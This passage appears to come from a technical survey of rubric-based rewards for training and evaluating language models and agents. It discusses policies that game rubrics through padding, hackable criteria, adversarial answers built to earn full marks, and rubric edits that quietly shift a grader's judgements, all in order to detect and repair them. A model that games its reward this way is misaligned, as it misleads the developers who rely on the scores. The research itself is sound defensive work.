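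In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply this model to rubric rewards by training a network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text. They use these values in place of fixed points. The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric indicate the same underlying quality. A rubric containing only completeness criteria could meet that assumption and still miss the padding. The method is therefore more useful for finding criteria that have stopped discriminating than for finding missing ones.

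The maintainer can test the criterion directly by collecting 50 attempts in which the agent deleted the wrong event, from older policies if necessary, and having the grader mark them. If the grader marks the criterion as not met in all 50, the criterion still works, and its true rate of false passes is probably below about 6%. If the grader passes many of them, the problem is the grader or the criterion's wording, and the perfect scores are weak evidence that the agent avoids this mistake.

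A working criterion that every attempt meets is usually worth keeping. In GRPO, it adds the same amount to each attempt's score, so its only downside is the extra grading. If the maintainer removes it and the policy later starts deleting the wrong events again, the score won't reflect it.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. It compares how the policy answers with and without access to the rubric.

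At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each of these answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the averages are −0.6 without the rubric and −0.4 with it. The gap is then −0.2, which means a typical token is about 82% as probable without the rubric as with it. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the figure rises to about 90%, and the policy is answering more as it would if given the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and a gap of zero would mean the rubric no longer makes a difference.

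This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the two runs with the weak grader, the panel gave such answers average rewards of 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science, and these averages changed little during training. Even before training, the model could satisfy most of the medical criteria when it could read them, scoring 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

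Within each of the four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, then levelled off or widened. The gap and the panel's reward always reached their best points within 100 steps of each other. In the medical run with the weak grader, both were best at step 250, but nothing in the training grader's reward indicated that training should stop. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped shrinking.

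To use the measure, a team needs access to the policy's probabilities, and the team can recognise a peak only after several more checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the measure on written answers, not on agents' trajectories.

The gap also can't reveal a missing criterion, because its standard for a good answer comes from the rubric. In the runs with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, and by then the rubric-free judges preferred the original model. A maintainer can use the gap to decide when to consult the panel, but still needs comparisons made without the rubric.

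### Naming the defect with RIFT

Once the tests point to the rubric, the maintainer has to work out what is wrong with it. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) offer a list of eight defects in *RIFT*, short for Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy. Three experts criticised rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by language models, and revised the list over four rounds until no new kinds of defect appeared. They covered 85 rubrics in total. The calendar examples below are constructed:

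| Group | Defect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | "The agent handles the event appropriately" |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One criterion covers finding, checking and deleting the event |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | "The agent deletes the right event", with no record of which one that is |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | The agent must use the search box, although the user didn't ask for that |
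| Content validity | Missing criteria | The user asks for a confirmation message, and no criterion covers it |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Most of the points are for the number of details in the closing message |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Most of the points are for opening the calendar and being polite |
| Consequential validity | Redundant criteria | The event is gone from the day view; the event is gone from the month view |

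These labels only partly match the three diagnoses. RIFT describes rubrics, so it has no label for a plain grading mistake, although a non-atomic criterion makes such a mistake more likely. "Low signal" applies to a rubric as a whole, so a rubric with one criterion that every attempt meets doesn't have this defect if its other criteria still separate good attempts from bad ones.

The label "missing criteria" covers only requirements that the task implies. A medical question doesn't clearly imply a word limit, so the padded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study fit "hackable" better. To apply that label, Qi and colleagues ask whether someone could easily get full marks with a poor answer. A maintainer can ask this before training, when a flaw is easiest to fix.

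In the final round, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Agreement was highest for "low signal" (0.86) and reasonable for "hackable" (0.74) and "missing criteria" (0.69). The round may have been small, since the agreement rates for all eight defects are consistent with a sample of ten rubrics. Rubrics with more defects were more likely to lead a judge to disagree with human preferences, but the correlation was only 0.16. The list is therefore useful for describing a problem, but the number of defects only weakly predicts how badly a rubric will perform.

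Qi and colleagues also tested whether language models could apply the labels to 50 other rubrics. Taking the better result from single runs and five-vote majorities, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.89 for "subjective" and 0.71 for "missing criteria". Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero for "hackable" because they didn't correctly identify any of the rubrics with this defect. There were only four such rubrics, so the exact score means little.

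A model misjudged one rubric for a question about saving contacts from a JSON file to a database. The rubric rewarded step-by-step guidance, explanations and suitability for beginners, but it didn't require the code to work. The human experts labelled it hackable because a polished answer with broken code could score well. The model flagged the subjective wording and the missing criteria but not the opportunity to cheat. A maintainer can reasonably let a model search for vague wording, but for now a person should try to write a bad answer that gets full marks.

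## Revising a rubric between releases

Once a maintainer knows what is wrong with a rubric, writing a correction may take only a few minutes. Checking whether the new version leads to better verdicts takes longer, because a criterion that rejects bad attempts can also reject good ones. Maintainers have time to check between releases, since the old version can stay in use until the new one is ready.

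### From a disagreement to a new version

A careful revision goes through these steps in order:

1. Collect attempts on which people disagree with the reward model.
2. Propose a change, and note which attempts suggested it.
3. Score labelled attempts that did not suggest the change, using both the old and the new version.
4. Break the results down by domain and look for errors that only the new version makes.
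5. Have someone other than the author approve or reject the change.
6. Give the new version a number, and record what changed and why.
7. Keep the old version in working order.

How a maintainer collects disagreements affects which errors turn up. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners check automatic verdicts on 100 outputs. Only one went through the results one output at a time. The others mostly looked at outputs that had failed a check, which can reveal false failures but not false passes. User complaints could have the opposite bias, because a user is likely to notice when an agent reports removing a calendar event that is still there. A random sample of both passes and failures avoids these problems.

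Some disagreements between a rubric's grades and people's don't call for a new rubric, because rewording a criterion wouldn't fix them. When Gandhi and colleagues compared their PowerPoint rubrics with human judgements, one person had accidentally edited the wrong slide and expected full marks. In another case, the grader mistook a farmer emoji for a king.

The third step needs separate attempts because an edit written to correct ten verdicts will usually correct those ten. The maintainer should also keep everything else in the reward model the same when comparing the two versions. On the PowerPoint tasks that required visual judgement, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 as the grader changed scores by 0.1 on average, which could easily hide the effect of a small edit.

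Shankar and colleagues suggest approving rubric changes through something like a pull request, in which a programmer submits a change and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect. The reviewer should see the verdicts that changed as well as the new wording. Keeping a working copy of the old rubric lets the team reverse the change later, or run both versions on a fixed set of past work (an anchor set) to see how far scores have moved.

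### Eight fewer false passes, five more false failures

The following numbers are invented. To stop the calendar agent from emptying the trash folder, the maintainer adds a criterion to the deletion rubric requiring that everything in the trash before the attempt still be there afterward. The maintainer then tests both versions of the rubric on 200 labelled deletion attempts, 100 successful and 100 failed.

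The old version makes 14 false passes and 6 false failures, and the new one makes 6 and 11, so total errors fall from 20 to 17. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the revision is an improvement. If a false failure is twice as harmful as a false pass, the five added false failures outweigh the eight removed false passes by 10 to 8, and the maintainer should reject the revision. The two versions are equally good when a false pass is 5/8 as harmful as a false failure.

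That calculation holds only if half of all attempts succeed in practice, as in the test set. The revision removes false passes from 8% of failed attempts and adds false failures to 5% of successful ones, so its value depends on how often the agent succeeds:

| Agent's true success rate | False passes removed per 1,000 attempts | False failures added per 1,000 attempts | Adopt if a false pass costs more than |
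|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56 | 15 | 0.27 false failures |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | 0.63 false failures |
| 80% | 16 | 40 | 2.5 false failures |
| 90% | 8 | 45 | 5.6 false failures |

A revision that is worthwhile for a weak agent can do harm for a strong one. If a false pass means a user permanently loses events and a false failure means somebody spends a minute checking, the revision is probably worthwhile even at a 90% success rate. If the team only wants to report an accurate success rate, the two errors may matter about equally, and the revision does harm when that rate is 80%.

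For training, by contrast, Li and colleagues' formula implies that the revision helps slightly at any success rate. The formula depends on the share of good attempts rewarded minus the share of bad attempts rewarded, and the revision raises this difference from 0.94 − 0.14 = 0.80 to 0.89 − 0.06 = 0.83.

The drop in total errors could also be luck. The revision changed 13 verdicts. If each change had an even chance of being a correction or a new error, eight or more corrections would occur about 29% of the time. A larger test set would help, and so does a breakdown by app:

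| App | Attempts | False passes removed | False failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 80 | 6 | 1 |
| Email | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Notes | 50 | 0 | 2 |

In the notes app, the revision only adds errors. The app has no trash folder, and the grader took the missing folder to mean that its contents were gone. In the other three false failures, the user had asked the agent to empty the trash. The maintainer could limit the criterion to apps with a trash folder and add an exception for users who want it emptied. This might keep all eight corrections and avoid all five new errors. But the maintainer would be basing this change on these 200 attempts, so testing it requires new labelled attempts.

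### Criteria that change during grading

This test treats the human labels as settled, but Shankar and colleagues found that grading outputs can change the criteria people need to grade them. They call this criteria drift.

The nine practitioners in the study had all built software with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to try EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. In the task provided, GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to a different task. EvalGen could suggest criteria, which the participants edited. GPT-4 then turned each criterion into several possible checks, written as code or as a prompt for a grader. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used those marks to choose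 the best check for each criterion.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities must be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

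Two participants interpreted a criterion about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted the name without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hash sign, so it matched only the second person's grades. More grades from the first person couldn't fix this, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

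The labels also became less reliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, and several changed their own earlier marks. If a maintainer's standard changes halfway through 200 labels, a rubric that matches the new standard will appear to make errors on the older half. The maintainer has to relabel that half before using it to accept or reject a revision.

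A rubric that someone wrote before seeing any output is best treated as a draft. In a study of EvalGen, one participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. Another, who had graded some outputs before choosing criteria, found rules that weren't in the prompt. But even participants who looked at outputs first refined their criteria later.

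The study shows that criteria drift happens, but it covers only nine people in short sessions, mostly on one task, so it doesn't show how common drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would eliminate it, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, but they didn't test this.

They also didn't measure whether the later criteria were better. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may be a sensible reading of what users need, or it may be a lower standard adopted because the model kept failing. A criterion that loosens whenever the policy fails it will hide the failure. A maintainer can guard against this by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the policy's results which version users would want.

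Later projects show how to get examples of good and bad work before a rubric is used. People can produce them by hand, as they did for PPT-Eval, or language models can write them.

### Two rounds of expert review

For PPT-Eval, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 draft the rubrics. Each rubric is a tree of checks that use code or a language model. Six experts reviewed the rubrics in two rounds, as part of 150 hours of human work on them. In the first round, each expert revised the rubrics for two of the 12 PowerPoint files. In the second, they swapped rubrics and corrected one another's work. They tested the rubrics on cases of no progress, partial progress and full completion to see whether the scores made sense.

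More than 81% of the drafts needed fixing. The paper gives examples of several kinds of correction:

| Task | Problem in the draft | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange a slide into three columns and add a comparison | It checked the slide's layout but not its contents | Add checks for the columns and the comparison |
| Replace "Liability" with "Debt" throughout | One missed word cost all the credit | Give credit for the share of words replaced |
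| Make a slide's background light blue | Fragile code tested the colour | Ask a model that can read images |
| Insert an agenda slide | A model compared every slide before and after | Use one program to find unwanted changes |

A reader could spot the missing checks in the first row, but the problem in the second row is easier to notice with a half-finished file to look at.

The experts also compared two rules for combining marks. The rule from *Mind2Web 2* gives no credit if an attempt scores 0 on any critical requirement. The one they adopted computes

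score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

where C is the average score on critical requirements and N is the average on the others. An attempt that meets one of two critical requirements and everything else scores 0 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one.

The researchers then checked the rubrics on 30 of the 120 tasks. Annotators made two to four finished files for each task, at set levels of completion, and the researchers compared the rubric's score with the expected range:

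| Level of completion | Expected score | Scores in the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0 and below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5 and below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 89% |

The rubrics identified untouched and finished work well, but often scored partial work on the wrong side of 0.5. The scores still put the work mostly in the right order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 between scores and levels. These errors would matter less to a team that reports only whether an attempt succeeded than to one that uses partial scores as training rewards.

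After this check, the researchers fixed the problems they had found in the sampled rubrics, and they say the published figures therefore slightly understate the final quality. That is plausible for those 30 tasks, although the paper doesn't report retesting the fixed rubrics. The check didn't cover the rubrics for the other 90 tasks. Some of those probably have problems too, since the sampled rubrics still had them after two rounds of review.

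### Testing a criterion on synthetic answers

Expert review is slow, so two projects test rubrics on answers written by language models. Both build a separate rubric for each question rather than revise a released library, but a maintainer could use the same acceptance tests.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty rubric. In each round, a language model proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one into smaller ones. Each new criterion has to pass two comparisons. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, including the new one, then edits it slightly so that it violates only the new one. Another model compares the two versions. If it prefers the unedited answer, the new criterion may be useful.

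This comparison has a weakness, because the edit may simply damage the answer. In the paper's example, a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing both steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it gives no reason. The criterion therefore looks useful, even though a good answer could explain the choice in one step.

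In the second comparison, a model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, such as a correct explanation in one step. It then edits the answer to meet the criterion. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. The system adds a criterion only if the answer that meets it wins both comparisons.

The researchers tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where the rubric should give the better answer the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass were right 71.1% of the time, and those from Rubrics on Trial were right 79.2% of the time. Accuracy was 76.1% with only the first comparison and 77.3% with only the second. It was 74.3% when a model compared the old and new rubrics by reading them, without any answers.

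Another experiment suggests that reading a rubric is a poor way to review it. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics from three collections and asked two language models to identify the better version. The models were right in 15% to 72% of cases when they saw only the rubric text, depending on the model and the collection, and in 65% to 91% when they compared answers written to fit each version. People might do better than these models, but the result supports showing a human reviewer some of the verdicts that the revision changes.

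The theory behind the method relies on the strong assumption that a trained policy satisfies its whole rubric and otherwise changes as little as possible. Under that assumption, comparing such answers gives the same ranking as training a policy on each rubric. Real policies may be far from meeting it. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy missed more than half of the presence criteria.

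As the paper describes it, the procedure for splitting a criterion can also remove that criterion without testing whether the rubric is better without it. The system deletes the original and adds back only the parts that pass, so if none pass, nothing replaces it. A maintainer who uses the method should test removals separately.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that checks a rubric for exploitable gaps before training starts. One model takes a finished draft of the rubric and tries to write a poor answer that gets full marks. For instance, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes. A separate judge must confirm that the flaw is real and makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair if the poor answer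 no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

This automates the advice to write a bad answer that gets full marks. Language models had searched for such flaws badly when they only labelled defects, and RubricArmor may do better because it requires an actual answer. When the researchers let the model describe possible flaws without writing an answer, accuracy on the nine sets fell from 77.1% to 71.7%, not much above the 70.1% for unrevised rubrics. On one set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, below that of the unrevised rubrics. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed flaws can penalise valid answers.

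The acceptance test still scores only the poor answer that suggested the repair, so it can miss a repair that also rejects good answers. For example, if the poor attempt empties the calendar's trash folder, the repair might forbid the agent to open the folder at all. The poor attempt would then fail, but so would every attempt that correctly deletes one event permanently. The reviewing model might flag this, but running the new version on known good attempts would be a more direct test.

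The scores in the two papers are not comparable, partly because the default models that write the rubrics are different. Even the same model gives very different results. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing rubrics in one go, none of the four JudgeBench categories in *Rubrics on Trial* exceeds 76%, while *Rubric Armor* reports 83.5% for JudgeBench as a whole. That is higher than the average of about 79% that *Rubrics on Trial* reports for its fully revised rubrics. Different prompts or model settings could be the reason. Before putting work into automatic revision, a team should probably see how much it can gain from a better initial prompt.

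The papers also report training runs, in which each method's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three policies, though often by a small margin. In *Rubrics on Trial*, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 79.1 on one benchmark after training with the new rubrics and 78.9 with the strongest competitor's.

### Reasons to change less

More revision doesn't always produce a better rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric at RAND, a research organisation. The simplest gave the grader an expert rubric in a single prompt. In the others, the grader:

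- used a version that a language model had rewritten to be clearer and more structured;
- marked a list of required items one at a time;
- used a tree of smaller criteria, with weights tuned on synthetic examples;
- used a prompt that a program called DSPy had optimised on synthetic examples.

They tested these methods with five graders on work that human experts had scored: student essays, answers about biology, agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The single expert rubric gave the most consistent results. The tree of criteria did worse than simpler methods, and the rewritten and optimised prompts often added noise or overfitted to synthetic data.

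According to the report, the single rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker graders, such as the open Prometheus models, which also used a single rubric. The figure therefore reflects the choice of grader more than the method of revision, and it does not measure the single rubric's lead over the more complex methods.

The way the researchers made the synthetic examples may explain some of the overfitting. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to earn a particular score, and the researchers kept the answer only if o4-mini gave it the same score. This removes many mistakes, but it probably also removes borderline answers, where the exact wording of a rubric matters most, leaving few hard cases for tuning a revision.

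Human review didn't catch the problem with the tree of criteria. The method has a person check the wording and weights, and Dev and colleagues found nothing to change. The criteria looked reasonable but graded worse than the original rubric, which is another reason to judge a revision by its verdicts.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the gains from Rubrics on Trial and RubricArmor. The RAND researchers started with expert-written rubrics, while the other two projects started with nothing or with a model's first draft, which leaves more to improve. The RAND tests also used older graders, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and didn't include reasoning models or small corrections based on real disagreements. The study is therefore good evidence against completely rewriting an expert rubric that works, but weaker evidence against fixing a criterion known to be wrong.

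Adding criteria can also be less useful than choosing them well. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues chose criteria for EvalGen themselves and compared it with SPADE, an automatic system. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On medical transcripts, EvalGen's three checks did exactly as well as SPADE's five. Similarly, among the automatic methods, Rubrics on Trial kept adding criteria after its accuracy had levelled off. RubricArmor improved its JudgeBench rubrics while their average length rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

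*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that natural-looking rubric edits can preserve a grader's agreement with people on a benchmark while shifting its judgements away from theirs in other domains. This differs from criteria drift because the human standard stays the same. The paper doesn't estimate how often ordinary revisions have this effect, but it shows that a stable benchmark score doesn't rule it out.

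A maintainer therefore needs labelled attempts from every domain where the new version will be used. If the calendar team had labelled attempts from only the calendar and email apps, it could adopt the trash criterion for those two and keep the old version for notes until it had labelled attempts from notes to test the criterion on.

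## Updating criteria while a model is being trained

Developers have much less time to test revised criteria during training than between releases, because the policy changes with every update and may develop a new undesirable behavior within a few steps. Several projects therefore let a language model (the rubric writer) propose new criteria during training and use them to compute the next reward.

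### New criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt and adds criteria to it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the policy can't learn to prefer the first.

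For each prompt, OnlineRubrics goes through five steps:

1. It takes eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. The rubric writer, o3-mini, reads one answer from each policy along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights.
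3. After eight such comparisons, a language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the current policy's answers against the human-written and new criteria together, and the weighted score becomes the reward.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

The prompt instructs the writer to watch for answers that game the rubric. It also forbids criteria drawn from the writer's own knowledge rather than from one of the answers. If the calendar agent started listing every tap in its closing message, the writer could compare that message with an older, shorter one and add a criterion against needless detail.

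The published algorithm keeps the human-written criteria throughout but starts with an empty list of additions each time a prompt comes up. A bad addition therefore affects only one update on that prompt, but a good one is also lost unless the writer finds it again.

### Results on rubrics that stayed fixed

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. They held back another 487 general prompts and 332 expert questions for evaluation, using fixed rubrics that people had written and that included none of the added criteria. Fixed rubrics are essential to the comparison because a system that also wrote its own evaluation criteria could raise its score by writing easier ones.

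The first two columns below give scores on the held-out rubrics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. The last two columns give the share of science and mathematics questions the policy answered correctly.

| Criteria used in training | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
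|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Fixed, human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| The same, plus fixed universal criteria | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
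| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the fixed human-written rubrics in every column. The largest gain is in the AlpacaEval win rate, from 46.4 to 55.0, but it shrinks to 2.4 points after the adjustment for length. The fixed rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16.4 points but left the adjusted one almost unchanged, which suggests that the policy mostly learned to write longer answers, consistent with the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The added criteria helped somewhat, but the universal criteria, which are the same for every prompt, did nearly as well after the adjustment.

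The gains on questions with definite answers are small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the rise from 36.2 to 38.1 is less than four questions. On GSM8K, the rise from 79.9 to 80.5 is about eight questions out of 1,319. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

On the held-out rubrics, the better version of OnlineRubrics gained 2.2 points on general prompts and 2.3 on expert questions. GPT-4.1-mini supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would gain on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the training, provides a better check. It compared each policy's answers with the original model's. On general prompts, the win rate was 62.2% after training on fixed rubrics and 68.2% with OnlineRubrics. However, its instructions told it to consider depth and level of detail as well as to ignore length.

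Adding criteria based on single answers came close to OnlineRubrics on the held-out rubrics but did worse elsewhere. Rezaei and colleagues take this as evidence for comparing pairs of answers. But the single answers came from the original model, so they didn't show what the policy had learned during training. The worse results could therefore be due to using single answers instead of pairs, or to leaving out the current policy's answers.

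The experiment also lacks a version in which the writer compares pairs once, before training, and the longer rubric then stays fixed. So the results show that the extra criteria helped, but not how much of the benefit came from updating them.

### A bound on the error from missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that a complete list of true criteria exists and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let g_U be the average training update under the complete list, and g_R the update under the rubric in use. Then

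‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ C × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

where the w's are the weights of the omitted true criteria. C measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and it doesn't depend on the rubric. In words, the error in the update is at most a constant times the total weight of what the rubric leaves out. The reason is that the two rewards differ only by the points for the omitted criteria. Since an answer either meets a criterion or doesn't, this difference can't exceed their total weight.

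Suppose the calendar rubric omits a criterion of weight 5 about synchronisation and one of weight 2 about short closing messages. The error is then at most 7C. If the writer adds the synchronisation criterion, this limit drops to 2C.

This argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric is a true one, which a language model can't guarantee. A spurious criterion gives or withholds points that the true reward doesn't, so its weight adds to the possible error in the same way. So does any mistake in the weight of a true criterion. The limit then becomes

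C × (weight of true criteria still missing + weight of spurious criteria + total error in the other weights)

If the writer adds only a spurious criterion of weight 3 that rewards the agent for listing every tap, the limit rises from 7C to 10C. If it also adds the synchronisation criterion, the limit is 5C. By this measure, a longer rubric is better only if it adds more true weight than spurious weight.

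The bound is only an upper limit. A spurious criterion does little harm in GRPO if every attempt fails it, because it doesn't change the order of the attempts, but it can do a lot of harm if half of them meet it. The bound also assumes that the grader's marks are correct.

The paper's appendix shows why spurious criteria are a practical concern. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, one version of OnlineRubrics added six criteria, five of them about protecting neurons. This may be a mistake in the figure, but if these criteria are real, they account for 18 of the 72 positive points in the combined rubric. The other version's 13 additions are on topic. Most reward additional material, such as a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up, and one rewards a concise answer. Updating a rubric during training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stop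 rewarding padding.

### Criteria that draw on search results

A rubric writer that relies only on a model's answers may not notice a fact missing from all of them. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by giving the writer search results. They train an 8-billion-parameter agent to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. Their method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics (RLER), keeps two sets of criteria for each question.

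The first set is permanent. For most questions, the system runs a web search before training, and GPT-4.1 writes criteria from the results. The second set changes as follows:

1. The policy attempts the question several times.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, what the agent found in its searches, and the existing criteria. It can add up to five criteria that reward strengths or penalise faults.
3. GPT-4.1-mini marks the answers against both sets, and the policy is updated.
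4. The system calculates the standard deviation of the marks for each changing criterion. It removes those with a standard deviation of zero and keeps a fixed number of those with the highest.

The last step limits the amount of grading and favours criteria that separate the current attempts. But a criterion can separate attempts without being important. If 8 of 16 calendar attempts have a bulleted closing message, scores on a criterion about bullets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible. If 1 of 16 deletes the wrong event, scores on a criterion against that have a standard deviation of 0.24. When there are too many criteria to keep, the system would drop the more important one first. A maintainer who borrows this rule should put criteria about serious failures in the permanent set.

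Shao and colleagues show the benefit of updating in a small demonstration. They trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, with one starting criterion about citing the first paper on the topic. The model sometimes answered in Python code, which the starting criterion didn't discourage. With evolving criteria, the writer penalised the code after it appeared, and it became less common.

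Search also made the criteria more specific. A language model classified 22% of the criteria written without search as requiring a particular fact, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. Most of this improvement therefore came before any updating.

In the main ablation, removing RLER's evolving criteria and keeping only the initial search-based ones lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. This tests updating more directly than anything in the OnlineRubrics paper, although RLER still changes the number of criteria as well as their timing. The benefit is modest compared with that of training as a whole, which raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Fixed criteria could probably have produced much of that gain.

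The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about ten weeks on 16 H100 chips. Updating the criteria is only part of that reinforcement learning run, but it also requires sending GPT-4.1 several long attempts for every question. A cheaper version used Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, both to write the criteria and to grade the attempts. After 1,000 steps it had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the version with the GPT models.

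### A shared library that changes during training

OnlineRubrics and RLER write criteria for one question at a time. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a small library of criteria for all questions. Unlike AdaptRubric's frozen library, this one changes throughout training.

ARBOR trains search agents to answer questions that require several facts. The basic reward measures how closely the agent's answer matches a known correct one. The agent attempts each question eight times, and if all eight answers are equally right or wrong, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. ARBOR adds criteria about how the agent searched, so these attempts can still receive different rewards.

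New criteria pass through three stages:

- **Admission.** A language model compares the best attempt at a question with the worst and with the second best, then drafts criteria. ARBOR keeps a draft if its scores vary enough between attempts and don't correlate negatively with answer quality.
- **Merging.** When eight drafts have accumulated, the language model combines recurring ideas into general criteria. A program rejects any that are too similar to existing entries.
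- **Retirement.** ARBOR removes a criterion if it repeatedly fails to separate attempts or if its scores come to correlate negatively with answer quality. The library holds at most six criteria, and a new one can replace the least discriminating.

Two criteria are active at each step. For each one, a grader compares pairs of attempts, and ARBOR converts the wins and losses into scores. It subtracts the group's average and adds a tenth of the result to the basic reward. It also reduces negative scores further. The known answers remain the main source of reward and also help filter out spurious criteria, which OnlineRubrics can't do. But this requires tasks whose answers a program can check, and the filter is weak, since even a correlation of zero passes.

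Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions:

| Reward used in training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, with GRPO | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Answer plus fixed criteria for each question | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Answer plus new criteria, discarded after one use | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| ARBOR | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

ARBOR did best at every size, and its lead over GRPO was almost the same when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in the training, judged the answers. The fixed criteria did poorly, but this is weak evidence against fixed criteria in general, because they differed from ARBOR's in other ways too. A model wrote them from the question and the correct answer without seeing any attempts, and the grader gave each attempt a single rating instead of comparing pairs.

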